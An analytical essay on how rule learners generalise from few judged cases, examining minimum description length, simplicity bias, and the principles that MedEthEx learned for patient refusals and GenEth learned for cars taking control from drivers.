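Hocquette and Cropper tested the functions on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. The tasks included recognising patterns in chess endgames, predicting which chemicals cause cancer in rodents, diagnosing battery faults in a satellite and transforming strings of text. None of the domains involved moral verdicts.

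On unseen test data, Error averaged 88% accuracy, ErrorSize 87% and MDL 83%. ErrorSize is closest to the minimal-hypothesis learner in the patient example because it minimizes errors and breaks ties by length. It ranked first or tied for first in 15 of the 25 domains, compared with ten for MDL and seven for Error. Preferring short rules produced more first places without raising average accuracy, which suggests that most of the wins were small.

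The effect of preferring shorter hypotheses varied by domain. Adding this preference to Error reduced accuracy by 4% on a drug-design dataset for Alzheimer's disease and raised it by 1% on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule. Adding it to FnFp reduced accuracy by 8% on a set of facts about sports and raised it by 3% on the string tasks. In many domains the preference made no difference, because the longer hypotheses just contained redundant literals.

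Minimising hypothesis size had a statistically significant effect on the artificial datasets but not on the real ones, and Hocquette and Cropper conclude that it does not improve performance on real-world data. They think the difference comes from where the data came from. People who design artificial datasets often build a simple relationship into them, and a preference for short rules helps a learner find it. Real data tend to be messier.

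That conclusion is slightly too simple, because they classify the string tasks as real-world data, and minimising size helped on those tasks under all three error measures. They attribute this gain to recursion, where a rule refers to itself, because recursive rules can be both short and general. Rules about whether to accept a patient's refusal would not normally be recursive.

The results on small datasets matter most for moral dilemmas. With fewer than ten positive examples, ErrorSize was more accurate than Error, and FnFpSize was more accurate than FnFp. Hocquette and Cropper take this as a sign that minimising size helps when data are limited. These results are the strongest experimental support here for using short rules in machine ethics.

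But the support is narrow, because only two of the 25 domains average fewer than ten positive examples per task. The string tasks have five positive examples and no negative ones, and the satellite task has hundreds of negative examples. Neither resembles a handful of dilemmas with balanced verdicts. When data is limited, Hocquette and Cropper advise trying Error and FnFp, neither of which minimises size.

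Which type of error a learner tried to avoid first made a larger difference than rule length did. With fewer than 100 positive examples, FnFp and FnFpSize were the most accurate of the seven. They try to cover every positive example first, so they tend to return general rules. In the patient example, a false positive means accepting the refusal of somebody who has misunderstood the treatment or is under pressure, so a user might not want a learner that treats false positives as less important than false negatives.

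These accuracy figures are also limited evidence about accidental features. Hocquette and Cropper used a dataset's existing training and test split where it had one, and otherwise split the data at random. In a random split, a correlation built into the dataset appears in both the training and test data, so a rule that exploited it would still score well.

### Minimum description length and the six patients

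MDL deserves a closer look because it is the only one of the seven functions that trades errors against length. Hocquette and Cropper's formula gives these costs for the original six patients:

| Hypothesis | Literals | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if over 65 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Accept if informed and voluntary | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Accept if informed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Accept if voluntary | 2 | 1 | 3 |
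| No rule at all | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Having no rule produces three errors because it leaves all three accepted patients uncovered. The ethicists' intended rule gets the same total score under this formula, so the six cases give the learner no reason to prefer it to having no rule. The age rule is the only one in the table whose reduction in errors outweighs the literals it adds.

If `over_65` were not in the vocabulary, the other four hypotheses would tie with a score of 3. A second set of six patients with the same pattern would break the tie, because the intended rule would still score 3, the lowest, while each half of it would score 4 and having no rule would score 6. This matches the experiments, in which MDL was significantly less accurate than the other functions with fewer than ten positive examples and learned nothing on the satellite task. Above 100 positive examples, it was the most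 accurate of the seven.

MDL can also keep an accidental rule that one of the judged cases contradicts. Suppose the ethicists require that a patient be informed, act voluntarily and have had time to reflect. They accept the refusals of four patients who meet all three requirements, aged 68, 71, 80 and 30. They challenge the refusals of three patients under 65, each of whom fails a different requirement.

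The age rule now makes one error, because it does not cover the 30-year-old. Its description length is two literals plus one error, or 3. The intended rule has four literals and no errors, for a total of 4. A rule with two of the three requirements covers one challenged patient, and a rule with only one requirement covers two, so each of these also totals 4. With no rule, the learner misses the four accepted patients, which again gives 4. The MDL learner would therefore return the age rule and treat the 30-year-old as an exception.

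Standard Popper allows no exceptions, so it would reject the age rule here. With only these four features, the shortest rule that fits all seven cases is the intended one. The MDL learner sets aside the one case that reveals the problem with the age rule.

More exceptions would eventually change the result. Each additional young patient whose refusal the ethicists accept adds one point to the age rule's total (length plus exceptions) and nothing to the intended rule's. With two such patients the rules tie at 4, and with three the age rule's total is higher. In general, an MDL learner of this kind switches from an accidental rule to the intended one when the number of exceptions exceeds the difference in length.

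Suppose a writer's habits make the accidental feature match the verdict 90% of the time, and the intended rule is two literals longer than the accidental one. If listing an exception adds as much length as one literal, the accidental rule loses its advantage after about 20 cases, when it has two exceptions on average. A learner that must fit every case would drop the accidental rule at the first exception, which comes on average at the tenth case.

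### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off in neural networks, which do not return explicit logical rules. It adds the number of bits needed to describe a model to the number needed to correct the model's predictions on each example. With few examples, the description makes up most of the total, so a simple model needs fewer bits even if it predicts less well. As examples accumulate, the simple model's corrections add up until a more complex and accurate model needs fewer bits overall.

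Researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits. A small network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the shape of the digit always determined the answer, but its colour also matched the answer in 75% of images. Networks trained on few images relied mainly on colour. With more images, they switched to shape, which is harder to learn but more accurate.

In another experiment, more data had the opposite effect. Marty and colleagues made 15% of the labels disagree with the digit's shape, so a network that used shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless, because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. But a column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 random patterns, which showed whether the colour's meaning was reversed. A network that memorised the patterns could combine them with the colour to work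 out every label.

The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, and on the patterns when they had more. Using the patterns made them more accurate on images from the same source, but this cue would fail if the patterns changed. Extra data can therefore lead a learner away from a simple shortcut and later towards a complicated one, if the complicated one predicts the labels better than the relevant feature does.

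Marty and colleagues used the description costs to predict the number of images at which networks would switch features. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976. That is strong evidence for the theory in a narrow setting, with networks that had two hidden layers, small images and features that the experimenters could vary separately. The networks also switched features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

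Their measure of simplicity also differs from a count of literals. They estimate a model's fixed cost from how quickly a network learns the feature, so a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. Colour is simple for a network in this sense, whereas `over_65` is simple for a rule learner because someone put it in the vocabulary as a single condition.

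## Which parts of MedEthEx's principle did its four cases support?

MedEthEx is a program that advises on what to do when patients refuse treatment. Its dilemma has only 18 possible cases, so we can check them all to see which answers follow from the ethicists' verdicts and which depend on the program's preference for constraining few duties.

### The eighteen cases

Anderson and colleagues distinguish three levels of harm that the treatment would prevent (none, mild or severe) and three levels of benefit (improvement in quality of life) that the patient would lose by refusing it. The refusal is either fully autonomous or less than fully autonomous. Together, these distinctions give 18 cases (3 × 3 × 2).

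A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the medical situation and the likely consequences. The decision must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from others or a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear. The ethicist combines all of this into one score before the program receives the case. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 on autonomy, accepting any other refusal scores +1, and trying again always scores −1.

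The first training case is the patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds. In the second, a patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a drug that could relieve some symptoms, because of a false rumour that the drug is unsafe. The third patient has incurable cancer but has convinced himself that he is cancer-free, so he refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The fourth has a large, noncancerous growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery, and his doctor believes depression is the reason.

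| Case | Harm | Lost benefit | Fully autonomous? | Verdict | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | severe | severe | yes | accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Virus | none | mild | no | accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Cancer | mild | mild | no | try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Growth | none | severe | no | try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The last column compares the right action with the wrong one on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

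### The learned principle

From these cases MedEthEx learned a principle with four disjuncts. A dash means that the disjunct sets no effective bound on that duty.

| Disjunct | Δnonmaleficence | Δbeneficence | Δautonomy | Advice in this dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | ≥ 3 | accept any fully autonomous refusal |
| 2 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 | accept if there is no harm and at most a mild loss of benefit |
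| 3 | ≥ 1 | – | ≥ −2 | try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and there is any harm |
| 4 | – | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 | try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the loss of benefit is severe |

Anderson and colleagues summarize this by saying that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

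Each bound is there to exclude a negative example, which is a judged case with its two actions swapped and the signs of its differentials reversed. In disjunct 3, the bound on nonmaleficence excludes the swapped version of case 2 (0, +2, −2), and the bound on autonomy excludes the swapped version of case 1 (+4, +4, −3). Together, these two bounds exclude all four negative examples, so the program leaves beneficence unconstrained. Anderson and colleagues attribute choices like this to the program's bias towards constraining few duties.

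The cases do support using disjuncts instead of fixed weights. Suppose the program gave each duty a positive weight, multiplied each differential by its weight and preferred the action with the higher total. Let *s* be the combined weight of nonmaleficence and beneficence, and *w* the weight of autonomy. To get case 3 right, 2*s* must be greater than 2*w*, so *s* must be greater than *w*. To get case 1 right, 3*w* must be greater than 4*s*, so *w* must be greater than *s*. No set of positive weights can get both cases right.

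### What swapping the actions rules out

Swapping strongly protects the program against one kind of accidental rule. A rule that always prefers the first action would cover all four positive examples, but it would also cover all four negative ones, so a single judged case eliminates it. In the earlier constructed example, the writer always listed the right answer first, so the option-order rule could fit any number of dilemmas. Adding a reversed copy of each dilemma, marked as a negative example, would eliminate that rule too.

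The same argument applies to rules that mention only the patient. Swapping the actions does not change the patient's age, so a rule that prefers the first action whenever the patient is over 65 covers both versions of a case or neither, and cannot separate them.

This protection is weaker when a rule can distinguish the two actions, as it can in this dilemma. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy and accepting always scores +1 or +2, so the action with the positive autonomy differential is always "accept". The size of the differential shows whether the refusal is fully autonomous. If the ethicists had supplied only cases 1 and 2, the single bound Δautonomy ≥ 1 would have fitted both cases and their swapped versions. That rule means "always accept", which contradicts the published principle in seven of the 18 cases. Cases 3 and 4 rule it out because their verdict is "try again".

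Age could return in the same way if someone added it to the vocabulary. Suppose, as a constructed example, that the first two patients were over 65 and the other two were younger. A principle with these two disjuncts would fit all four cases and their swapped versions:

- the patient is over 65 and Δautonomy ≥ 1
- the patient is 65 or younger and Δbeneficence ≥ 1

Under this principle, the doctor would accept older patients' refusals and challenge those of younger patients who had any benefit to lose. It has four conditions, while the principle MedEthEx learned has eight bounds. MedEthEx could not have learned the shorter principle because its vocabulary does not include age, but swapping the actions would not have ruled it out.

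### What the four verdicts settle

How much of the published principle follows from the verdicts alone? The answer depends on what we assume about cases that nobody judged. The calculation here is not from the MedEthEx articles, and it uses two assumptions:

- More harm or more lost benefit never weakens the case for trying again.
- Fuller autonomy never strengthens the case for trying again.

These are close to what Anderson and colleagues call a "commonsense inference": if an action is right in one case, it is also right in any case where every duty favours it at least as much as in the first.

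Case 1 then settles all nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal. If the doctor should accept such a refusal even when the harm and the lost benefit are both severe, the doctor should also accept it when less is at stake. For refusals that are not fully autonomous, the other three verdicts settle seven of the nine cases:

| | No lost benefit | Mild loss of benefit | Severe loss of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
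| **No harm** | accept (from case 2) | accept (case 2) | try again (case 4) |
| **Mild harm** | open | try again (case 3) | try again (from cases 3 and 4) |
| **Severe harm** | open | try again (from case 3) | try again (from cases 3 and 4) |

The four verdicts are therefore enough to determine 16 of the 18 answers, even without a preference for short rules. In both of the remaining cases, refusing the treatment leads to harm but no loss of benefit.

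A preventive drug could produce such a case if a patient who feels well refused it because of a false rumour. The drug would not improve the patient's quality of life, but it would probably prevent some harm later. Under disjunct 3, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind. The four training cases don't show what ethicists would advise, because none of them includes harm without lost benefit.

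A principle that required harm *and* lost benefit would fit the four verdicts just as well. It would need a third bound in disjunct 3, such as Δbeneficence ≥ 1, and the bias against extra bounds excludes it. (It would also need another disjunct to recommend accepting the refusal in the two open cases. Otherwise the program would have no advice to give.)

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their learner extends some disjuncts beyond what the training cases strictly imply. They call disjunct 2 "somewhat speculative" because its bounds are lower than the values in case 2. This extension does not affect the advice in any of the 18 cases, however, because every answer from disjunct 2 already follows from the verdicts. The same is true of disjunct 4, but the missing bound in disjunct 3 does change some of the advice.

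The scoring may explain why harm and lost benefit appear together. In the cancer case, Anderson and colleagues count dying sooner as a harm and missing out on a somewhat longer life as a lost benefit, so the same few months affect both scores. The antibiotic case also has equal levels of harm and lost benefit. If an ethicist routinely records one bad outcome under both duties, harm and lost benefit will keep appearing together in further cases, and the program will not learn which of them matters. Cases of harm alone might also be rare under that scoring, although Anderson and colleagues include them among the 18.

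### Does harm count for more than benefit?

This small gap affects the main philosophical claim about the result. Anderson and colleagues write that the learned principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. Under the principle, any harm justifies trying again with a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is severe.

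The verdicts already settle what to do when benefit alone is at stake: the doctor should accept the refusal if the loss is mild and try again if it is severe. To compare the two duties, we need the corresponding answers for harm alone, and those are the two open cases. Our assumptions allow three ways to fill them in:

| Mild harm alone | Severe harm alone | Duty with more weight |
|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | beneficence |
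| accept | try again | neither |
| try again | try again | nonmaleficence |

All three are compatible with the four verdicts. The middle row corresponds to a simple rule that treats the duties equally. Mild harm or a mild loss of benefit counts as one point and a severe one as two, and the rule is to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the total is at least two. The virus patient has one point, while the cancer patient and the patient with the growth have two each, so the rule gives the right answer for all of them. It also accepts the antibiotic patient's refusal, which is fully autonomous.

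The training cases therefore don't support the claim that harm matters more. MedEthEx reached the bottom row because leaving beneficence out of disjunct 3 made the principle one bound shorter. The claim may still be correct, and many ethicists would probably accept it, but support for it would have to come from their judgments about cases that involve harm but no lost benefit.

The 2006 article treated the principle as evidence for Ross's view, whereas Anderson and Anderson's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) cited Ross's view as support for the principle. A view and a principle can each make the other more credible if they were reached independently. But the relevant part of this principle came from a setting in the learner, so its agreement with Ross is weak evidence for either.

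Another difficulty with the comparison is that harming seems most clearly worse than failing to help when someone inflicts the harm. When a doctor accepts a refusal, the illness, not the doctor, causes the harm that treatment could have prevented. The 2009 article accounts for this by describing Ross's view as covering both causing harm *and allowing it*, which makes the contrast with failing to help much less clear.

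### Leaving out one case at a time

Another way to see what each verdict contributed is to remove it and look for a simpler rule that fits the other three. Without case 2, for example, the doctor could try again whenever a refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient would lose any benefit. In MedEthEx's format, that takes only two disjuncts:

- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δbeneficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

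The first part of the rule recommends accepting the antibiotic patient's refusal, and the second recommends trying again with the cancer patient and the patient with the growth. Neither part mentions harm. The rule also recommends trying again with the virus patient, who would lose only some relief from symptoms, but the ethicists rejected that. It differs from the published principle in the two open cases as well, because it never recommends trying again based on harm alone.

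In fact, for each of the four cases there is a simpler rule that fits the other three and gets that case wrong:

| Case left out | When to try again under a simpler rule | Answer for the missing case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | any harm or a severe loss of benefit, however autonomous the refusal | try again (wrong) |
| 2. Virus | not fully autonomous, with any loss of benefit | try again (wrong) |
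| 3. Cancer | not fully autonomous, with a severe loss of benefit | accept (wrong) |
| 4. Growth | not fully autonomous, with any harm | accept (wrong) |

These calculations check which rules fit the cases without running MedEthEx, which might have learned a different rule from three cases. They do show that none of the four cases was redundant, because each rules out a plausible principle that ignores autonomy, ignores harm or gives the wrong weight to benefit. Four randomly chosen cases would be unlikely to rule out all of these principles, so MedEthEx's success depended a good deal on the people who selected its examples.

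The ethicists could have closed the remaining gap by replacing the cancer patient with a patient whose refusal was not fully autonomous and would lead to mild harm but no lost benefit. A verdict of "try again" for that patient would have settled every case with any harm and a less than fully autonomous refusal. Together with the verdicts in cases 1, 2 and 4, it would have determined all 18 answers. The published principle would then have followed from the four verdicts and the two assumptions, without the bias, and its greater weight on harm would have been based on an actual judgment.

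### Checking the principle against further cases

Anderson and colleagues treat the first learned principle as open to revision, following Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. If a new verdict conflicts with a disjunct, the program changes the disjunct. Until then, they think it is safe to assume that the disjunct is right about the cases it covers. Anderson and Anderson are more cautious in their later description of GenEth, where they recommend using learned principles for "provisional determinations about untested cases".

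This is a reasonable way to handle incomplete evidence, as long as someone judges the cases in which the rival principles disagree. Another patient with severe harm, severe loss of benefit and full autonomy would add nothing. Anderson and Anderson's 2009 article describes a fifth patient, who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds when the likely complications are mild. The principle correctly recommends accepting the refusal. But this already follows from the original antibiotic case, in which the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even though the patient will probably die, so the fifth case does not help to decide between "any harm" and "harm plus lost benefit".

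The developers had answers for the two open cases, which involve harm alone. Anderson and colleagues report that disjunct 3 covers its own training case and five of the remaining cases. The answers to only three of those five follow from the verdicts. The other two are the open cases, so the developers must have counted "try again" as correct in both. Anderson and Anderson also say that the principle gives the correct answer in all 14 cases outside the training set.

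For the answers to the four cases, Anderson and colleagues relied on the intuitions of their team's ethicist and of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote a 1989 book about making decisions for other people. The 2009 article says that the answers came from Buchanan and Brock's discussion of *similar* cases and that the developers believe bioethicists agree on these answers. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) call the correctness of the answers an assumption and object more generally to relying on ethicists' intuitions.

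So the check compared the principle with answers the developers had drawn from a book and from their own ethicist. Neither article describes a separate panel that judged the 14 cases without seeing the principle, or explains why "try again" is right when harm occurs without lost benefit. The comparison is some evidence that the principle matches the developers' considered views, but much weaker evidence that ethicists in general would choose "any harm" over the alternative.

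The answer matters in practice because Anderson and Anderson also used the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor. Contacting the supervisor replaces MedEthEx's option of trying again. Many drugs prevent harm without making the patient feel better, so such a system could regularly encounter the kinds of cases that the original four left open.

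Suppose ethicists did judge the mild version and decided that the doctor should accept the refusal. Disjunct 3 would then cover a negative example, so the program would have to add the bound Δbeneficence ≥ 1. It would also need a new disjunct for the new verdict. The disjunct with the fewest bounds is Δbeneficence ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, which places no limit on harm. With the same bias, the program would therefore recommend accepting the refusal even when the harm was severe, although the ethicists had considered only mild harm. Beneficence would count for more than nonmaleficence, the opposite of the view attributed to Ross. The ethicists would have to judge the case where only severe harm was at stake before the program would recommend that the doctor try again in that case.

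## Did GenEth's driving principle pick up the wrong feature?

Unlike MedEthEx, which had its three duties and their scales before any cases were entered, GenEth starts with no duties, and an ethicist adds them while entering cases. Its developers worked on it from 2012 to 2014, according to their project website, Machine Ethics, and a journal version followed in 2018. One of their examples is whether a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. Anderson and Anderson published the intermediate principles as well as the final one, so we can see what each new case changed. After four cases, one of the reasons for taking control was preventing collisions, although preventing harm to people would have fitted the verdicts just as well.

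### How GenEth builds a principle

The user names a dilemma and its two possible actions, then enters cases. For each case, the user states which action is better, lists the ethically relevant features, and gives each action a whole-number score for how strongly each feature is present (positive) or absent (negative). GenEth attaches to each feature a duty to maximise or minimise it. As in MedEthEx, the program turns these scores into duty differentials and adds a copy of each case with the actions swapped as a negative example.

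Whenever the user enters a case, the program rebuilds the principle by adjusting the lower bounds in its disjuncts:

1. It starts with one disjunct whose bounds are all at their lowest possible values, so the disjunct covers every case, positive and negative.
2. It raises the bounds until the disjunct covers no negative case.
3. If some positive cases are now uncovered, it adds another disjunct with the lowest possible bounds and raises those until the disjunct excludes every negative case but still covers at least one of the remaining positive ones.
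4. It sets the newly covered cases aside and repeats the third step until no positive case is left.

In a 2013 paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson illustrate the search with a single duty. The better action satisfies the duty (+1) and the worse one violates it (−1), so the differential is +2, or −2 with the actions swapped. The principle's lower bound on the differential starts at −2, and the search stops after raising it to −1, which excludes the swapped case. But a bound of −1 also allows a differential of 0, so under the principle each of two equally good actions is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson give this as a reason to treat verdicts on untested cases as provisional. If the user enters such ties as negative cases, the bound rises to 1.

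### The six driving cases

The driving example uses five features, and the duty is to maximise each of them. The numbers below are differentials between the right action and the wrong one.

| Case | Right action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
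| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay, with another vehicle close behind | take | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | take | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | take | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

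"Take" means that the car should take control, and "leave" means that it should leave the driver in control. In case 4 the driver is alone and cannot change lanes, and the vehicle behind will hit the car if the car brakes suddenly. Taking control does not fully avoid a collision and scores −1 on preventing collision, while leaving the driver in control scores −2. The scores for preventing harm are much further apart, at +2 for taking control and −2 for leaving the driver in control.

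### What the first four cases taught

The principle developed like this:

| Cases entered | Principle |
|---|---|
| 1 | Δautonomy ≥ −1 |
| 1 and 2 | Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) |
| 1 to 3 | no change |
| 1 to 4 | Δlane ≥ 1, or Δcollision ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −3) |

Here Δcollision and Δharm are short for the differentials on *preventing* collision and *preventing* harm, so higher numbers are better.

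The hospital case did not change the principle, which already gave the right answer. But the principle did not include speed or harm. It left the driver in control because the driver wanted control and was staying in the lane, and it would have done the same for anyone speeding for fun. An ethicist who looked only at the verdict could have concluded that the principle allowed for emergencies.

Case 4 required a new disjunct, and the program could use a bound on either collision or harm for it. (This comparison, like the other calculations below, is not in the GenEth papers.) A disjunct that recommends taking control in case 4 must not cover case 1 with the actions swapped, because that would mean taking control from a driver who is safely changing lanes. The swapped case 1 has a differential of −2 on autonomy and 0 on every other duty. Case 4 has the same values except on collision and harm,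 so a bound on either duty is enough to separate the two. Δcollision ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ 1 each exclude all four negative cases. With either bound, the principle has three disjuncts and five bounds, the minimum for these four cases.

GenEth returned the one about collisions. Anderson and Anderson do not describe a rule for breaking such ties. In the disjunct that leaves drivers in control, the program broke a similar tie the other way. It used a bound on harm to exclude case 4 with its actions swapped, although Δcollision ≥ 0 would also have worked.

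Preventing collisions is a real duty, so it is a relevant feature, unlike a patient's age. It may have been part of the ethicist's reason for the verdict. But in this case harm differs by four points and collision by only one, and the learned disjunct leaves out harm.

### The driver about to hit a person

The choice could have caused harm in case 6, where a driver is about to hit a person and has not braked. Under the four-case principle, taking control satisfies none of the principle's three disjuncts. It fails the lane disjunct because neither action affects lane-keeping. It fails the collision disjunct because Anderson and Anderson understand collisions as damage to vehicles, so they score both actions 0 on that duty even though the car is about to hit somebody. It fails the remaining disjunct, which requires a differential of at least −1 on autonomy, because taking control scores −2.

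Leaving the driver in control satisfies that last disjunct, because its differentials are 0 on lane-keeping, +2 on autonomy and −2 on preventing harm, and the lower bound on preventing harm is −3. Under the four-case principle, the car would therefore let the driver hit the person. It would also let the driver in case 5 keep speeding.

Replacing Δcollision ≥ 1 with Δharm ≥ 1 would not have been enough to solve the problem. The principle would have recommended taking control in case 6, but the disjunct with the bound of −3 would still have recommended leaving the driver in control. That bound is so loose because leaving the driver in control did worse on harm in only one judged case, case 4, where the difference was four points, and −3 is the lowest bound that excludes that case.

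Once the ethicist enters case 6, the program must use the duty to prevent harm. Case 6 differs from the swapped case 1 only on that duty, so any disjunct that covers case 6 and excludes the swapped case 1 must have a bound on harm. Case 6 also separates the two duties, because it keeps the harm of case 4 and removes the collision. The same comparison shows that case 2 requires a bound on lane-keeping and case 5 a bound on speed. Of the four cases in which the car should take control, only in case 4 could the program choose the feature.

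### The final principle

GenEth produced five disjuncts from all six cases. Anderson and Anderson (2015) reprinted the same cases and bounds a year later in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*. The last column shows which training cases satisfy each disjunct.

| Disjunct | Conditions | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Δlane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Δcollision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Δharm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
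| 4 | Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| 5 | Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1, Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 1 |

(The 2014 text assigns case 1 to disjunct 4 and case 5 to disjunct 5, which appears to be a slip. Case 1 has a speed differential of 0, so it cannot meet disjunct 4, and case 5 has an autonomy differential of −2, so it cannot meet disjunct 5.)

The hospital case now falls under the disjunct about harm, which is closer to the reason a person would give for letting the driver speed. The disjunct about collisions, disjunct 2, is still there, but the principle would fit all six cases without it because case 4 also satisfies disjunct 3. GenEth stops considering cases once a disjunct covers them, and no later step checks whether another disjunct has made that one unnecessary.

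Disjunct 4 is also longer than the cases require. The driver in case 5 is much further over the limit than the one rushing to hospital, and has no emergency. The single bound Δspeed ≥ 3 would separate the two cases by the amount of speeding alone, but GenEth returned two bounds, which together amount to "prevent speeding unless that would cause harm". The longer rule is plainly better here, because the shorter one would support taking control from a driver who was racing to hospital at very high speed.

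The shortest principle of this form has four disjuncts and seven bounds, while the published one has five disjuncts and nine bounds. The shorter one drops the collision disjunct and uses Δspeed ≥ 3. GenEth tends to constrain few duties, but it did not shorten its principle this far, and one more example shows why that was fortunate.

### When each action beats the other

Suppose a driver is about to hit an empty parked car. Nobody will be hurt, the driver is in the right lane and the speed is legal. Taking control would prevent the collision but reduce the driver's autonomy, so the differentials for taking control are +2 on collision and −2 on autonomy. This is an ordinary example of the dilemma, since Anderson and Anderson's definition includes drivers about to hit an object.

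Taking control satisfies disjunct 2. With the actions swapped, the differentials are −2 on collision and +2 on autonomy, which satisfy disjunct 5 because it has no bound on collision. The principle therefore prefers taking control to leaving the driver in control, and also the reverse. The seven-bound principle would be worse. It has no disjunct about collisions, so it would leave the driver to hit the parked car.

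Staying in lane can also conflict with preventing harm, as when a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian and taking control would steer the car back towards the pedestrian. Taking control scores better on staying in lane (+2) and much worse on preventing harm (−4). It satisfies disjunct 1, which requires only that the action be better at keeping the car in its lane. Leaving the driver in control satisfies disjunct 3, so each action is again preferred to the other.

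None of the six cases tested this conflict. Case 1 comes closest, since the driver leaves the lane to avoid an object. But both actions in that case are scored as leaving the lane and preventing the collision, so they differ only on autonomy.

In all six cases, the actions differ by two points on autonomy. If we keep that difference fixed and let the other four differentials take every whole-number value within GenEth's ranges, there are 3,645 possible dilemmas. The final principle prefers each action to the other in 2,575 of them, or 71%, and prefers only one action in the remaining 1,070. The six cases therefore left most of these dilemmas unsettled. The 71% figure is not an estimate of how often the principle would fail on the road, because real dilemmas would not be spread evenly over these combinations, and many of the combinations involve three or four conflicting duties at once.

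Anderson and Anderson were right to be cautious about this principle. They write that it comes from relatively few cases and does not cover the whole range of behaviour expected of such a system, "nor all the interactions possible of the behaviors that are present". They expect that further cases will refine it. The two-way preferences are examples of these missing interactions.

One could read a two-way preference as a tie, since Anderson and Anderson allow actions to be equally preferable. On that reading, steering the car back towards the pedestrian is as good as letting the driver swerve, which is hard to accept. Ties of this kind also interfere with the principle's intended use. Anderson and Anderson describe preference as transitive, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C, so that a system can sort its possible actions from best to worst. Consider three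 things a car could do after taking control:

| Action | Staying in lane | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | +1 | −2 |
| Brake in lane | +1 | 0 |
| Swerve | −1 | +2 |

The principle ranks holding course above swerving because holding course is better at staying in lane, and swerving above braking because swerving is better on harm. But it doesn't rank holding course above braking, since the two are equally good at staying in lane and holding course is two points worse on harm. The ranking is therefore not transitive, and a program that used it to sort these actions could produce different orders depending on which pairs it compared first.

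Anderson and Anderson prefer GenEth's method to decision trees partly because a tree learned from the same cases covers fewer cases outside the training set. Covering more untested cases is useful only if the principle does not also cover their swapped versions. A rule that covers fewer cases may just give no answer where the ethicists have not yet given one.

### Disjuncts that rest on one case

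Four of the five disjuncts in the driving principle each cover only one training case. Machine learning researchers call a disjunct that covers few training examples a *small disjunct*, and have known for decades that such rules tend to be unreliable. The classic paper is Holte, Acker and Porter's *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (1989). *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of the research, reports that later studies confirmed over many datasets that small disjuncts have much higher error rates than large ones. In its example of the decision-tree learner C4.5 on a dataset called Vote, the smallest disjuncts accounted for 20% of the correctly classified test examples but more than 90% of the errors.

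Disjunct 1 has had few opportunities to fail. It has covered one positive case, in which a driver was weaving about on an empty road, and excluded six negative ones. None of the negative cases had a positive lane differential, so none could have revealed an exception. Yet disjunct 1 applies whenever one action is better than the other at keeping the car in its lane, whatever else is at stake. This condition holds for two of the five possible lane differentials (+1 and +2 on a scale from −2 to +2).

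The research on small disjuncts does not give us an error rate for GenEth. It compared small disjuncts with large ones in principles learned from much more data, and GenEth's six cases are too few to produce large disjuncts. A disjunct that rests on one case can also mention the right feature. Given the vocabulary, case 2 could only have produced a rule about lane-keeping, and staying in lane is presumably why the ethicist wanted the car to take control. Disjunct 1 lacks its exceptions. Disjunct 2 lacks them too, and its one case didn't determine which feature the rule should mention.

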